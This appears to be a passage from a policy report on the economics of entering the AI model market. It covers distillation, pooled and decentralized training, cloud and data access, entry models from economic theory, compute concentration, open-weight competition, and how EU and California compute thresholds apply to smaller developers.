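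The sums involved are small for a developer. At the price per request in Larsen and Wollbrink's GPT-5 example, 13 million exchanges would cost about $290,000. Even if the real exchanges cost ten times as much, because coding sessions are long and Claude is more expensive, the bill would be about 2 per cent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development computing in a year. MiniMax also had to pay to train its own model on the answers.

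Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching internet addresses, account data and the timing of product releases, but it did not publish the underlying records. It competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for tighter chip controls. It does not estimate how much MiniMax's model improved. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The answer depends on more than the technique, because the same training is legitimate when the provider of the stronger model agrees to it.

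A smaller firm that ignores the terms risks losing its account and perhaps being sued, and it may have to tell customers where its training data came from. It can avoid the problem by distilling from an open-weight model whose licence allows this, or from its own model. Cursor used Composer 2.5 as its own teacher. When the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, the developers inserted a short reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They then trained the model to make the better predictions without the reminder.

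### Sharing a training run

In a consortium, members contribute money, data, engineers or a grant of computing time, and together train one model. Germany's SOOFI works this way. BigScience, an earlier international project, trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. Each member pays only part of the bill but gets the same model as its partners. If the weights are open, firms that paid nothing get it too. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries and irrigation systems. In her account, a shared resource is unstable if members can take from it without contributing. This suggests that consortia suit a common base model, which members then adapt and sell separately, and that they will often need public money.

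Some groups pool chips over the internet instead. In a normal cluster, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model over home connections, with the same exchange after every step, would take about 5,000 years.

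Developers get round this by exchanging less data. With the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the accumulated change. The method's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality. Sites can also compress what they send. For Covenant-72B, the company Covenant AI had each participant send only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, which shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Participants recorded what they had left out and added it to later updates (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

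Pluralis Research splits the model itself across participants, so nobody has to hold all of it and owners of gaming-class GPUs can take part. Its open run in 2026 lasted 40 days, according to *Agora* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Trinity Large's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10bn | 1tn | Up to 14 servers (112 H100s) | 6 × 10^22 | 5% |
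| Consilience | Nous Research | 40bn | 1.2tn | Not given | 3 × 10^23 | 22% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72bn | 1.1tn | About 25 at a time at most | 5 × 10^23 | 37% |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6bn | 0.5tn | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 | 2% |

The compute figures assume 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the figure of 25 participants is estimated from Covenant's published batch sizes and number of steps. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so although anyone was allowed to join the run, in practice only owners of expensive servers could.

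Models trained on pooled computing have improved quickly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, INTELLECT-1 32.7 and Consilience 24.2. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a normal data centre on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison loose. Llama 2 did better than Covenant-72B on several of the other tests.

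Training over the internet wastes some computing time. INTELLECT-1's servers trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so they were training about 84 per cent of the time. Quality also falls as more sites train separate copies. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result. Pooling is therefore worthwhile when the chips would otherwise sit idle, but a firm that has to rent chips at market prices gains nothing by spreading them across sites.

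Participants also need a reason to contribute honestly. Covenant AI used a blockchain-based reward system in which a validator measured how much each participant's update improved the model and gave negative scores to those who seemed to be copying others. Anyone can download the finished Covenant AI weights, whereas under Pluralis's method no single party ever holds the complete weights. Pluralis's method would suit a group that wants to share control of a model, but not a firm that wants to run its own copy.

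All of these runs are far from the frontier. INTELLECT-1 used about one eight-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and Covenant-72B used about one-thousandth. The compute of the largest internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this pace can last, because organisers would have to attract enormous numbers of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is below today's frontier but about 16 times the compute of Trinity Large.

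Pooling may be more useful for reinforcement learning, in which most of the work is generating attempts. Separate machines can do this using slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 servers this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. Anysphere did something similar inside its own network, using clusters in the US and Europe to generate attempts with its trillion-parameter model. After each training step, it sent out only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes, through ordinary cloud storage. Prime Intellect nevertheless trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

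### Making cloud computing easier to buy

Most smaller developers will keep renting computing power from cloud companies, so rental terms matter to them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips, invest in AI developers, sell those developers' models and build competing models. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) judge that the three companies' influence has so far been positive on balance, because they have lowered the cost of entry and there is little evidence that they have restricted developers' choices. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, although Meyers and Bourreau state that the views are their own. They also see a risk that customers become locked in, and note that the three companies seem to win an even larger share of AI developers' business than of general cloud business.

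Switching rules address part of this. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and bans charges for switching from January 2027. For a training run the saving is small. The 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large would take up roughly 70 terabytes as text. Moving them out of a cloud at 9 US cents a gigabyte, a common list price, would have cost about $6,000. The rules do little about small buyers' main complaint, multi-year commitments with large upfront payments. They are more useful once a firm has customers and its product depends on one provider's software.

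Competition authorities could also limit exclusive deals, in which a developer buys all its computing from the cloud company that invests in it. A ban would let developers look for better prices elsewhere and might leave more customers for smaller clouds. But start-ups could lose funding, because cloud companies often invest in them to win their business. Meyers and Bourreau recommend judging such deals case by case and acting only on well-documented problems.

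The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead calls for spot and forward markets in computing time, like those for commodities, because start-ups cannot afford the long contracts that large cloud providers often require. Market sources told MeriTalk at the time that no such market existed. On a spot market, a firm buys hours for immediate use at the current price. With a forward contract, it fixes the price now for hours it will need later. Training Trinity Mini took about 550,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.1 million at $2 an hour. If the price rose by 60 per cent, as the price of a one-year H100 contract did, between planning and training, the bill would grow by $660,000. A forward contract would protect the firm against that increase.

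GPU-hours are harder to standardise than oil or wheat. Chips differ by generation, and 512 chips in one building with fast links between them are far more useful for pre-training than the same number spread over ten sites. A market in single GPU-hours would help firms that fine-tune or run models, but pre-training would need contracts for whole clusters, which may have too few buyers and sellers for steady trading.

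Chipmakers can also extend credit. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia began offering AI cloud companies large numbers of chips without full payment upfront, in return for a share of the revenue the chips earn. Nvidia argues that young AI companies often cannot finance computing even when they have long-term customers. But the credit goes to the cloud company, so a model developer benefits only if that company offers shorter contracts or lower prices. Because Nvidia shares the rental revenue, it also has a reason to prefer high rental prices.

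### Data that smaller firms can share

Most of the runs in the table above used free data. Covenant AI took nearly all of its 1.1 trillion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and Pluralis used another, FineWeb-Edu. A new developer can start without building its own web crawler, but its competitors can use the same text. Public collections are also weakest in small languages and specialised fields.

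In *Public AI*, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) call for governments to fund high-quality datasets as public goods, with rules that stop companies from taking the value without giving anything back. They also want at least one fully open model, with its data and code published, that is nearly as capable as the best closed systems. A small firm that built on such a model would avoid the doubts about data provenance that helped push Arcee into pre-training.

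Some owners will not publish their data but might let others train models with it. Garrido-Merchán describes two ways to do this. In a data cooperative, members jointly own and manage a collection. In federated learning, each organisation trains on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. A group of hospitals or banks could use federated learning to build a specialised model without handing over patient or customer files, but it would still have to agree on who may use the model and who pays to maintain it. A small firm can also buy a licence from a publisher or archive, but a large laboratory can usually pay more, and an exclusive licence would prevent the smaller firm from using the data.

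Records of how people use a product are harder to obtain. Anysphere could build realistic tasks because it already had a popular coding tool, but a new firm has no such records. Meyers and Bourreau name a user's usage history as one of the few areas where regulators may need to step in. If customers had the right to take that history to a new supplier, a smaller developer could adapt its model to them from the start.

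## Whether more entrants would mean more competition

Grants, shared models and cheaper chips all lower the cost of becoming a model developer. Supporters of these policies expect more developers to enter the market, leading to lower prices and better products. Economic theory supports that expectation in some markets and undermines it in others.

### How the cost of entry limits the number of firms

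The simplest account is the Cournot model, named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Firms sell identical products, and each decides how much to supply. Suppose the price is a − Q, where Q is the total that all firms supply and a is the highest price any buyer would pay. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter, which here is the cost of developing a model. It also pays a cost c for each unit it sells, which is the cost of running the model for a customer. With n firms in the market, each earns most by supplying (a − c)/(n + 1) units. The price is then c + (a − c)/(n + 1), and each firm's profit is

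((a − c)/(n + 1))² − F

New firms enter as long as they can make a profit. Setting the profit to zero gives the number of firms the market can support:

n = (a − c)/√F − 1

Since n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, cutting F by three quarters doubles n + 1. If a − c is 4 and F is 1, three firms enter and charge 1 more than their running cost per unit. If F falls to 0.25, seven firms enter and the margin halves to 0.5.

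A subsidy achieves less than a real fall in costs, even if it brings in the same number of firms. In the example, buyers' total gain from the market rises by about 1.6, from 4.5 to 6.125. If the government pays three quarters of each firm's entry cost, it spends 5.25 so that seven firms, rather than three, develop the same product. A case for subsidising entry therefore has to rest on something outside the model, such as products that differ from one another, or open weights that other firms can reuse.

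### Sutton's objection

The formula treats F as fixed, but AI developers choose how much to spend on quality. John Sutton analyzed the effects of this choice in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Ford and Stern (2011) restate the argument in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. If technology alone sets the entry cost σ, a market of size S supports about √(S/σ) firms, so larger markets have more firms. Once the market is large enough, however, each firm can profit by spending more on research or advertising to win customers from the others. Spending then grows with the market, and the number of firms stops rising.

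In Ford and Stern's worked example, this race begins at a market size of 1,000, when there are about three firms. In a market ten times larger, their equations give about 2.66 firms. Cutting the basic entry cost by three quarters raises that to only 2.73, because at that size the basic entry cost is a small part of what each firm has to spend. Without the race, the same market would have about 10 firms, and the cut would double the number to 20.

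A market with few firms isn't necessarily bad for buyers. Ford and Stern measure consumer welfare as quality divided by price. This ratio keeps rising after the race begins because quality improves much faster than prices rise. Their measure doesn't account for other objections to concentration, such as dangers to safety or liberty.

Frontier AI resembles Sutton's markets in that the leaders' spending rises so fast that a developer with a fixed budget falls further behind every year, and most of that spending goes on experiments the leaders could choose not to run. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) likewise describes fierce competition among the leading developers alongside economies of scale that may lead to concentration. But quality spreads more easily in AI than in food and drink. A smaller developer can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers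 or start from open weights, whereas a drinks company cannot copy a rival's reputation.

Leading developers can limit this copying. In the model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an incumbent can keep a rival out either by sharing less of its technology, which lets it keep its price high, or by committing to a low price. If the rival's entry cost is low enough, withholding technology no longer works, and the incumbent has to cut its price or accept the competition. A subsidy that lowers entry costs could therefore reduce prices even if the subsidised firm never sells anything.

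### Subsidies for firms that adapt a model

Most firms that apply for public computing time adapt an existing model. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) analyse this situation in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* as a game between one foundation model provider and two competing firms that fine-tune the model on their own data. Their example is the legal assistants that Harvey and Thomson Reuters built on OpenAI's models.

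The provider first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for running the fine-tuned model. The two firms then choose how much data to train on, see the quality of each other's products and set their own prices. Each product's quality equals the quality of the base model plus V, the amount of data the firm trains on. Fine-tuning costs the provider c_F × V² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm c_V × V², so both costs rise faster than quality.

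A compute subsidy always benefits consumers in this game, because cheaper fine-tuning leads firms to train on more data. The benefit exceeds the public cost only if c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold, because firms add little data even with the subsidy when computing or data preparation is expensive. An overly generous subsidy also wastes money, since firms then fine-tune more than the improvement is worth.

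Policies that strengthen price competition, such as rules that make prices easier to compare, have the opposite pattern. They lower prices but also reduce the reward for quality, so firms train on less data. Consumers gain on balance only when c_F + 2c_V is above a second threshold. Stronger competition on quality, for example through rules against exaggerated claims, always helps consumers but reduces the two firms' profits. (One passage of policy advice in the paper reverses the conditions for subsidies and price competition, but the formal results support the version here.)

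The game's assumptions limit what governments can learn from it. The number of firms is fixed, so the game cannot show whether a subsidy would bring in new developers. The provider keeps its model on its own servers and has no competitor, whereas real firms can download an open-weight model. The subsidy goes to the provider, as a discount on its computing costs. The thresholds are not in dollars, so nobody can tell which side of them a real market is on.

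In the game, subsidies become more worthwhile and price-competition rules less so as chips get cheaper. Data preparation may not get cheaper at the same rate, and it counts double in the calculation. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours of expert work on 30,000 legal questions for its assistant, and free GPU-hours would not have reduced that work.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total.

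Ownership of chips is more concentrated than their use, because cloud companies rent many of theirs out. Epoch AI's central estimates of the computing power used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running at the time, which puts the five laboratories' share at 38 per cent, or half if new chips take longer to install than it assumes. The remaining chips run everything from recommendation systems to open-weight models, and include those that smaller developers rent.

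The share of computing power left for other developers may shrink. OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year, while the world total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the total, and both kept quadrupling while the total kept tripling, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and chip production may not keep up.

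Public computers are too small to change these shares. The Hopper chips in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 together amount to one seven-hundredth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. At full size, the EU's seven planned gigafactories would hold perhaps 600,000 chips. Newer chips will count for more than an H100, but the world total will also be several times larger by then. Governments can use public computers to give a particular developer the chips for a training run, but not to make computing power much less concentrated.

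### Frontier models

The market for the most capable models fits Sutton's account well. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The survey put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56 per cent. For 2026, the respondents expected 53 per cent for OpenAI and 18 per cent each for Anthropic and Google. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares. The three expected shares alone give 3,457, and a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 under the 2023 American merger guidelines.

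The leading companies still compete hard. Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for businesses, tracks the share of its mostly American customers that pay each AI provider. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI by 34.4 per cent to 32.3, having quadrupled its share in a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). By September the figures were 43.8 and 40.6 per cent, according to the newsletter Big Technology. These figures count paying firms, not the amounts they spend, so they do not contradict the survey.

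This rivalry has improved models more reliably than it has lowered prices. OpenAI raised its prices by up to 92 per cent with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tripled the cost of processing images. Customers may still have got more for their money, as in Ford and Stern's example, if the new models finished tasks that the old ones could not.

Entry at this level has been very expensive. xAI, the most recent entrant among the five, had about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has since agreed to rent one of its two main data centres to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Even the largest public grants, such as EUROPA's, are far below this scale.

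### Cheaper models that are good enough

Entry has changed the market for somewhat weaker models much more, mainly through open weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far these models lag at release. The lag is the time from the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index to the day the open model's weights became public.

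| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows until someone releases a better open model. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla, which promotes open models, estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Leading laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the real gap longer.

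Open weights lower prices because any cloud company can offer the same model. A company that hosts a downloaded model doesn't pay to train it, so its fixed cost (F in the Cournot formula) is small, and many firms can enter and compete on price. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its v4 flash model in July 2026, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18 for it, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. On a standard set of tests, DeepSeek's most capable model cost an average of $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Anthropic's Fable $2.75. Fable was the most capable of the three, so part of the cost difference reflects quality.

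Prices across the market are falling too. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell by 21 per cent in a month, and predicts that new entrants will speed this up. This average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so it does not show that any one model became a fifth cheaper.

Low prices make it hard for the developer to earn back the cost of training. DeepSeek paid to develop v4 flash, yet another company can sell it for a third less. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, but closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue between May and September 2025. These figures cover different periods, and open models gained many users in between, but heavy use does not necessarily bring in much money.

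For a smaller developer, this may be the hardest market of the three. Interconnects describes adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated", with a few getting most of the users even though open models far outnumber closed ones. Arcee's Trinity competes with free models from Alibaba and Moonshot, and any cloud company can offer Trinity itself for less than Arcee does. Arcee's valuation shows that investors expect customers to pay for an American model of known origin, but that forecast may prove wrong.

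Downloadable weights also give small customers only limited independence. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 chips. The best open model that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index in September. Most small firms that want a strong open model will therefore rent access to it from a host, though they can switch hosts without changing models.

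Several developers that entered below the frontier have since been acquired. Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, OVHcloud bought Dragon LLM, and SpaceX bought Anysphere. Of the three buyers, only SpaceX, which owns xAI, was a frontier developer. The other two purchases combined smaller companies and may have produced stronger competitors. The prospect of a sale also attracts investors, so a ban on acquisitions might reduce entry. However, a government that pays a developer to secure an independent supplier can lose that independence if the developer is sold.

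### Specialised and local-language models

Lower entry costs matter most in small markets. Suppose the Cournot formula gives n = 0.5 for legal software in Latvian, so no firm can enter and cover its costs. Cutting the entry cost F by three quarters doubles n + 1 from 1.5 to 3, which leaves room for two firms. A small market is also less likely to set off Sutton's race, because winning the market is not worth spending hundreds of millions.

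The results of the EU's first grand challenge support this up to a point. Tilde's model for small languages and Textgain's hate-speech detector, both publicly funded, gave buyers something they could not easily get elsewhere. However, the results do not include prices, and a new model does not lower prices in a market that had no supplier before.

The main threat to these developers comes from outside their market. A general model that improves in every language can replace a specialised Latvian model even if the general model's developer never targeted Latvia. A specialist that owns rare data, or whose model is already part of its customers' work, is safer than one whose only advantage is a better score.

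### Do subsidies enrich the cloud companies?

The critics' concern has some support in theory. In Qian and colleagues' game, a compute subsidy always raises the model provider's profits, but the firms that fine-tune can end up worse off if computing is expensive, because they prepare more data and the provider charges them more to run the improved model. Vouchers carry a similar risk in practice, because extra money for buyers mostly pushes up the price when chips are scarce. Davies and Vipra's interviewees also warned that a government that insists on AI-specific hardware narrows its choice of suppliers and weakens its bargaining position.

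The sums have been small so far. At India's subsidised price, all the GPU-hours it had approved by August 2026 are worth about $6.5 million, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in an hour and a half. Programmes of this size do not make the cloud companies noticeably richer. Gigafactories, however, involve far more public money, and their main supplier is likely to be an American chipmaker.

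Stopping the subsidies would not make the cloud market less concentrated, and smaller developers would still have to rent from the same companies at full price. Davies and Vipra suggest changing the rules alongside the spending. Regulators could require fair access to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers depend on, or restrict cloud companies from competing with the developers who rent from them. Public computing centres could set aside some capacity to test chips from smaller manufacturers. This would be less convenient, because software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes to run well on others.

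### Is the real barrier finding customers?

Uljan Sharka's complaint about cautious technology buyers is part of a wider argument that training a model is easier than selling it. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 65 per cent of companies preferred to buy AI from established vendors, because they trusted them and found their products easier to fit into existing systems. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. In its model, cheaper entry brings in many more products, but customers' attention is limited and products that already have some tend to attract more, so a few of the many firms win nearly everything.

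Anysphere's history fits the argument, since its coding tool was popular before the company trained Composer 2. Tilde also already had a translation business where it could use its model. Dragon LLM's tiny number of downloads shows that a model without a ready group of users can get little use.

Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian disagrees, writing that "newcomers can disrupt market leaders in a matter of months". Anthropic's growth is the main example, and 81 per cent of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey used models from at least three families, so buyers are willing to add suppliers. But Anthropic already had billions of dollars and one of the strongest models in the world. Its success shows that customers will switch for a better product, but new entrants would still need the money to train one.

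Spending on AI is concentrated, which may help a small developer. Ramp reports that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these businesses are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies that can compare models themselves. A new developer might need only a few dozen such buyers, though they are also the most likely to leave when a better model appears. The median firm would cost much more to win relative to the revenue it brings in. It spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, so a company with 100 staff would bring in less than $20,000 a year even if it moved its entire AI budget.

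## Which training runs the compute thresholds catch

If grants, open weights and cheaper chips bring in more developers, regulators have to decide which developers to watch closely. They cannot test every model, so lawmakers in the EU and California sort models by training compute. EU guidance treats a model above 10^23 FLOP as probably general-purpose, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. California's SB 53, which also set up the CalCompute commission, sets its threshold at 10^26.

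### Why lawmakers count FLOP

A developer has to reserve chips well before a large run, so it can estimate its compute use before it starts, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. After the run, a regulator can compare the developer's figure with records of the chips and the running time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, adds that a high enough threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers.

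Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. A model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters together, but its practical skills improve less evenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to pass-or-fail scoring, which hides gradual progress. The article argues that pass or fail is often what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. A regulator can therefore roughly estimate a model's general strength from its compute, but can't tell whether it has a particular dangerous skill.

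An accurate check of a model's training compute needs the developer's own logs. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has one method based on hardware and one based on the model's design. The design method gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Arcee's Trinity Large. An inspector using the hardware method, who knew only that Arcee had run 2,048 B300 chips for 33 days and assumed the usual 15 to 35 per cent utilisation, would have estimated between 1.7 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is too high because Arcee's real utilisation was about 11 per cent. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers told EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

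### The EU's two lines

The 10^23 threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the AI Act. The Commission chose compute as the measure because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so developers have one number to check instead of two. The Commission proposed a different figure in its public consultation and changed it after dropping academic and non-profit research models from its reference examples.

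A model above the 10^23 FLOP threshold counts as general-purpose only if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. Even then, the threshold is only indicative. A system that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can be inside them. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission exempts open-weight developers from the documentation requirement if they don't charge for the model and it carries no systemic risk.

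Above 10^25 FLOP, developers must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold applies to total compute, including pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Developers must estimate this total before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that they will exceed the threshold, giving the compute to two significant figures. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total in case later training takes it over.

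The 10^25 threshold can miss models that pose a systemic risk and catch models that don't, and the Act allows for both errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not match the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, cannot use its safety measures as an argument, and must meet the duties while the Commission decides.

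This right of rebuttal should help smaller developers in particular. The Commission's guidelines treat "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, and they take into account how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP uses about a fortieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so its developer would have a good case for rebuttal.

The duties also depend on release, because the Act's definition leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before they put them on the market. According to a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, this leaves a gap, because the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. The guidelines narrow the gap by counting some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as running a process that is essential to a service for customers.

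### The one-third rule

A firm that modifies someone else's model normally takes on none of these duties. It becomes the provider of a new model under the guidelines only if the change is significant, and the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The firm then has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the new model is presumed to be one too, and the firm takes on the heavier duties.

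The Commission made the limit relative because training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more compute than training a small one on it. For Trinity Large, the one-third limit is about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An EU Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours provides at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the limit, but the largest British grant would put the firm over it.

If a base model's training compute is unpublished and a firm cannot estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a systemic-risk model that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or $4 million to $19 million at this section's prices. For any other general-purpose model it is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $40,000 to $190,000, which a Fast Lane grant could cover. Developers therefore help their downstream users by publishing training compute.

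California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a fixed threshold instead. A firm that used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have been responsible for the result as a new covered model. That much compute costs $36 million to $170 million, so hardly any small firm would have reached the threshold.

### What each line costs to reach

The table shows the range of costs for a single run at each threshold, calculated with the cost equation from the favourable to the unfavourable ends of Epoch AI's estimates for utilisation and price.

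| Threshold | FLOP | GPU-hours (H100-class) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 80,000 to 190,000 | $0.12 million to $0.56 million |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | 8 million to 19 million | $12 million to $56 million |
| California SB 53, frontier model | 10^26 | 80 million to 190 million | $120 million to $560 million |

These sums leave out earlier experiments, which add to the bill but do not bring the finished model any closer to the line.

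California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much to reach as the EU's upper threshold of 10^25. A venture-funded start-up could pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but a run of 10^26 would cost more than most of them raise in total. California's law, SB 53, also counts compute used for retraining, and it applies its heaviest duties only to companies above a revenue limit.

### Where smaller developers fall

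Smaller developers have trained models on both sides of the EU's lower compute threshold, but nearly all are below the upper one, as the next table shows. The compute figures are estimates for pre-training.

| Training compute | Models | Public grants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 | Pluralis-8B (3 × 10^22), Dragon LLM's 3B model (6 × 10^22), INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10^22) | EU Playground, EU Fast Lane, India's average project |
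| 10^23 to 10^25 | TildeOpen (4 × 10^23), Soofi S (5 × 10^23), Trinity Large (1.3 × 10^24) | Largest British grant, largest EU Large Scale grant, EUROPA's prize (3 to 8 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | None of those covered so far, with one possible exception | None |
| Above 10^26 | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) | None |

No public grant provides enough compute on its own to train a model past 10^25 FLOP. Among the models, only Domyn's 355-billion-parameter system may have passed that level. It was pre-trained on 13 trillion tokens in two stages, which would have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP if every parameter was active for every token.

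EUROPA, the EU-funded frontier model that Domyn's consortium is building, could fall above or below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The public computing time alone would leave it below. Domyn also owns Colosseum, whose 5,760 Blackwell chips could supply the remaining compute needed to cross the threshold in one to six and a half weeks, depending on utilisation. The model's design matters just as much. With all of its roughly 500 billion parameters active, it would cross the threshold after only 3.3 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model trained on 20 trillion tokens would stay below it if fewer than about 83 billion parameters were active.

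Domyn should already know the answer, because training had begun by late October 2026 and the estimate is due before the main run. In a consortium the coordinator is usually the provider, so the duties would fall mainly on Domyn. Open weights would no longer exempt it from the documentation rules. If the model outperforms the state of the art, as the consortium intends, the consortium will also struggle to argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

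Arcee faces a similar choice with the model of more than a trillion parameters it wants to train. Its new funding would pay for a run above 10^25 FLOP. But if the model had 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, it would need 52 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, three times as many as Trinity Large used. Developers choose sparse designs to save money, but these designs also keep them below the threshold for the heavier rules.

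### How a fixed line ages

Grok 4 used about 50 times as much training compute as the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, frontier runs would have passed that threshold around early 2023. The threshold has not changed since then, so it has caught models ranked steadily lower by compute.

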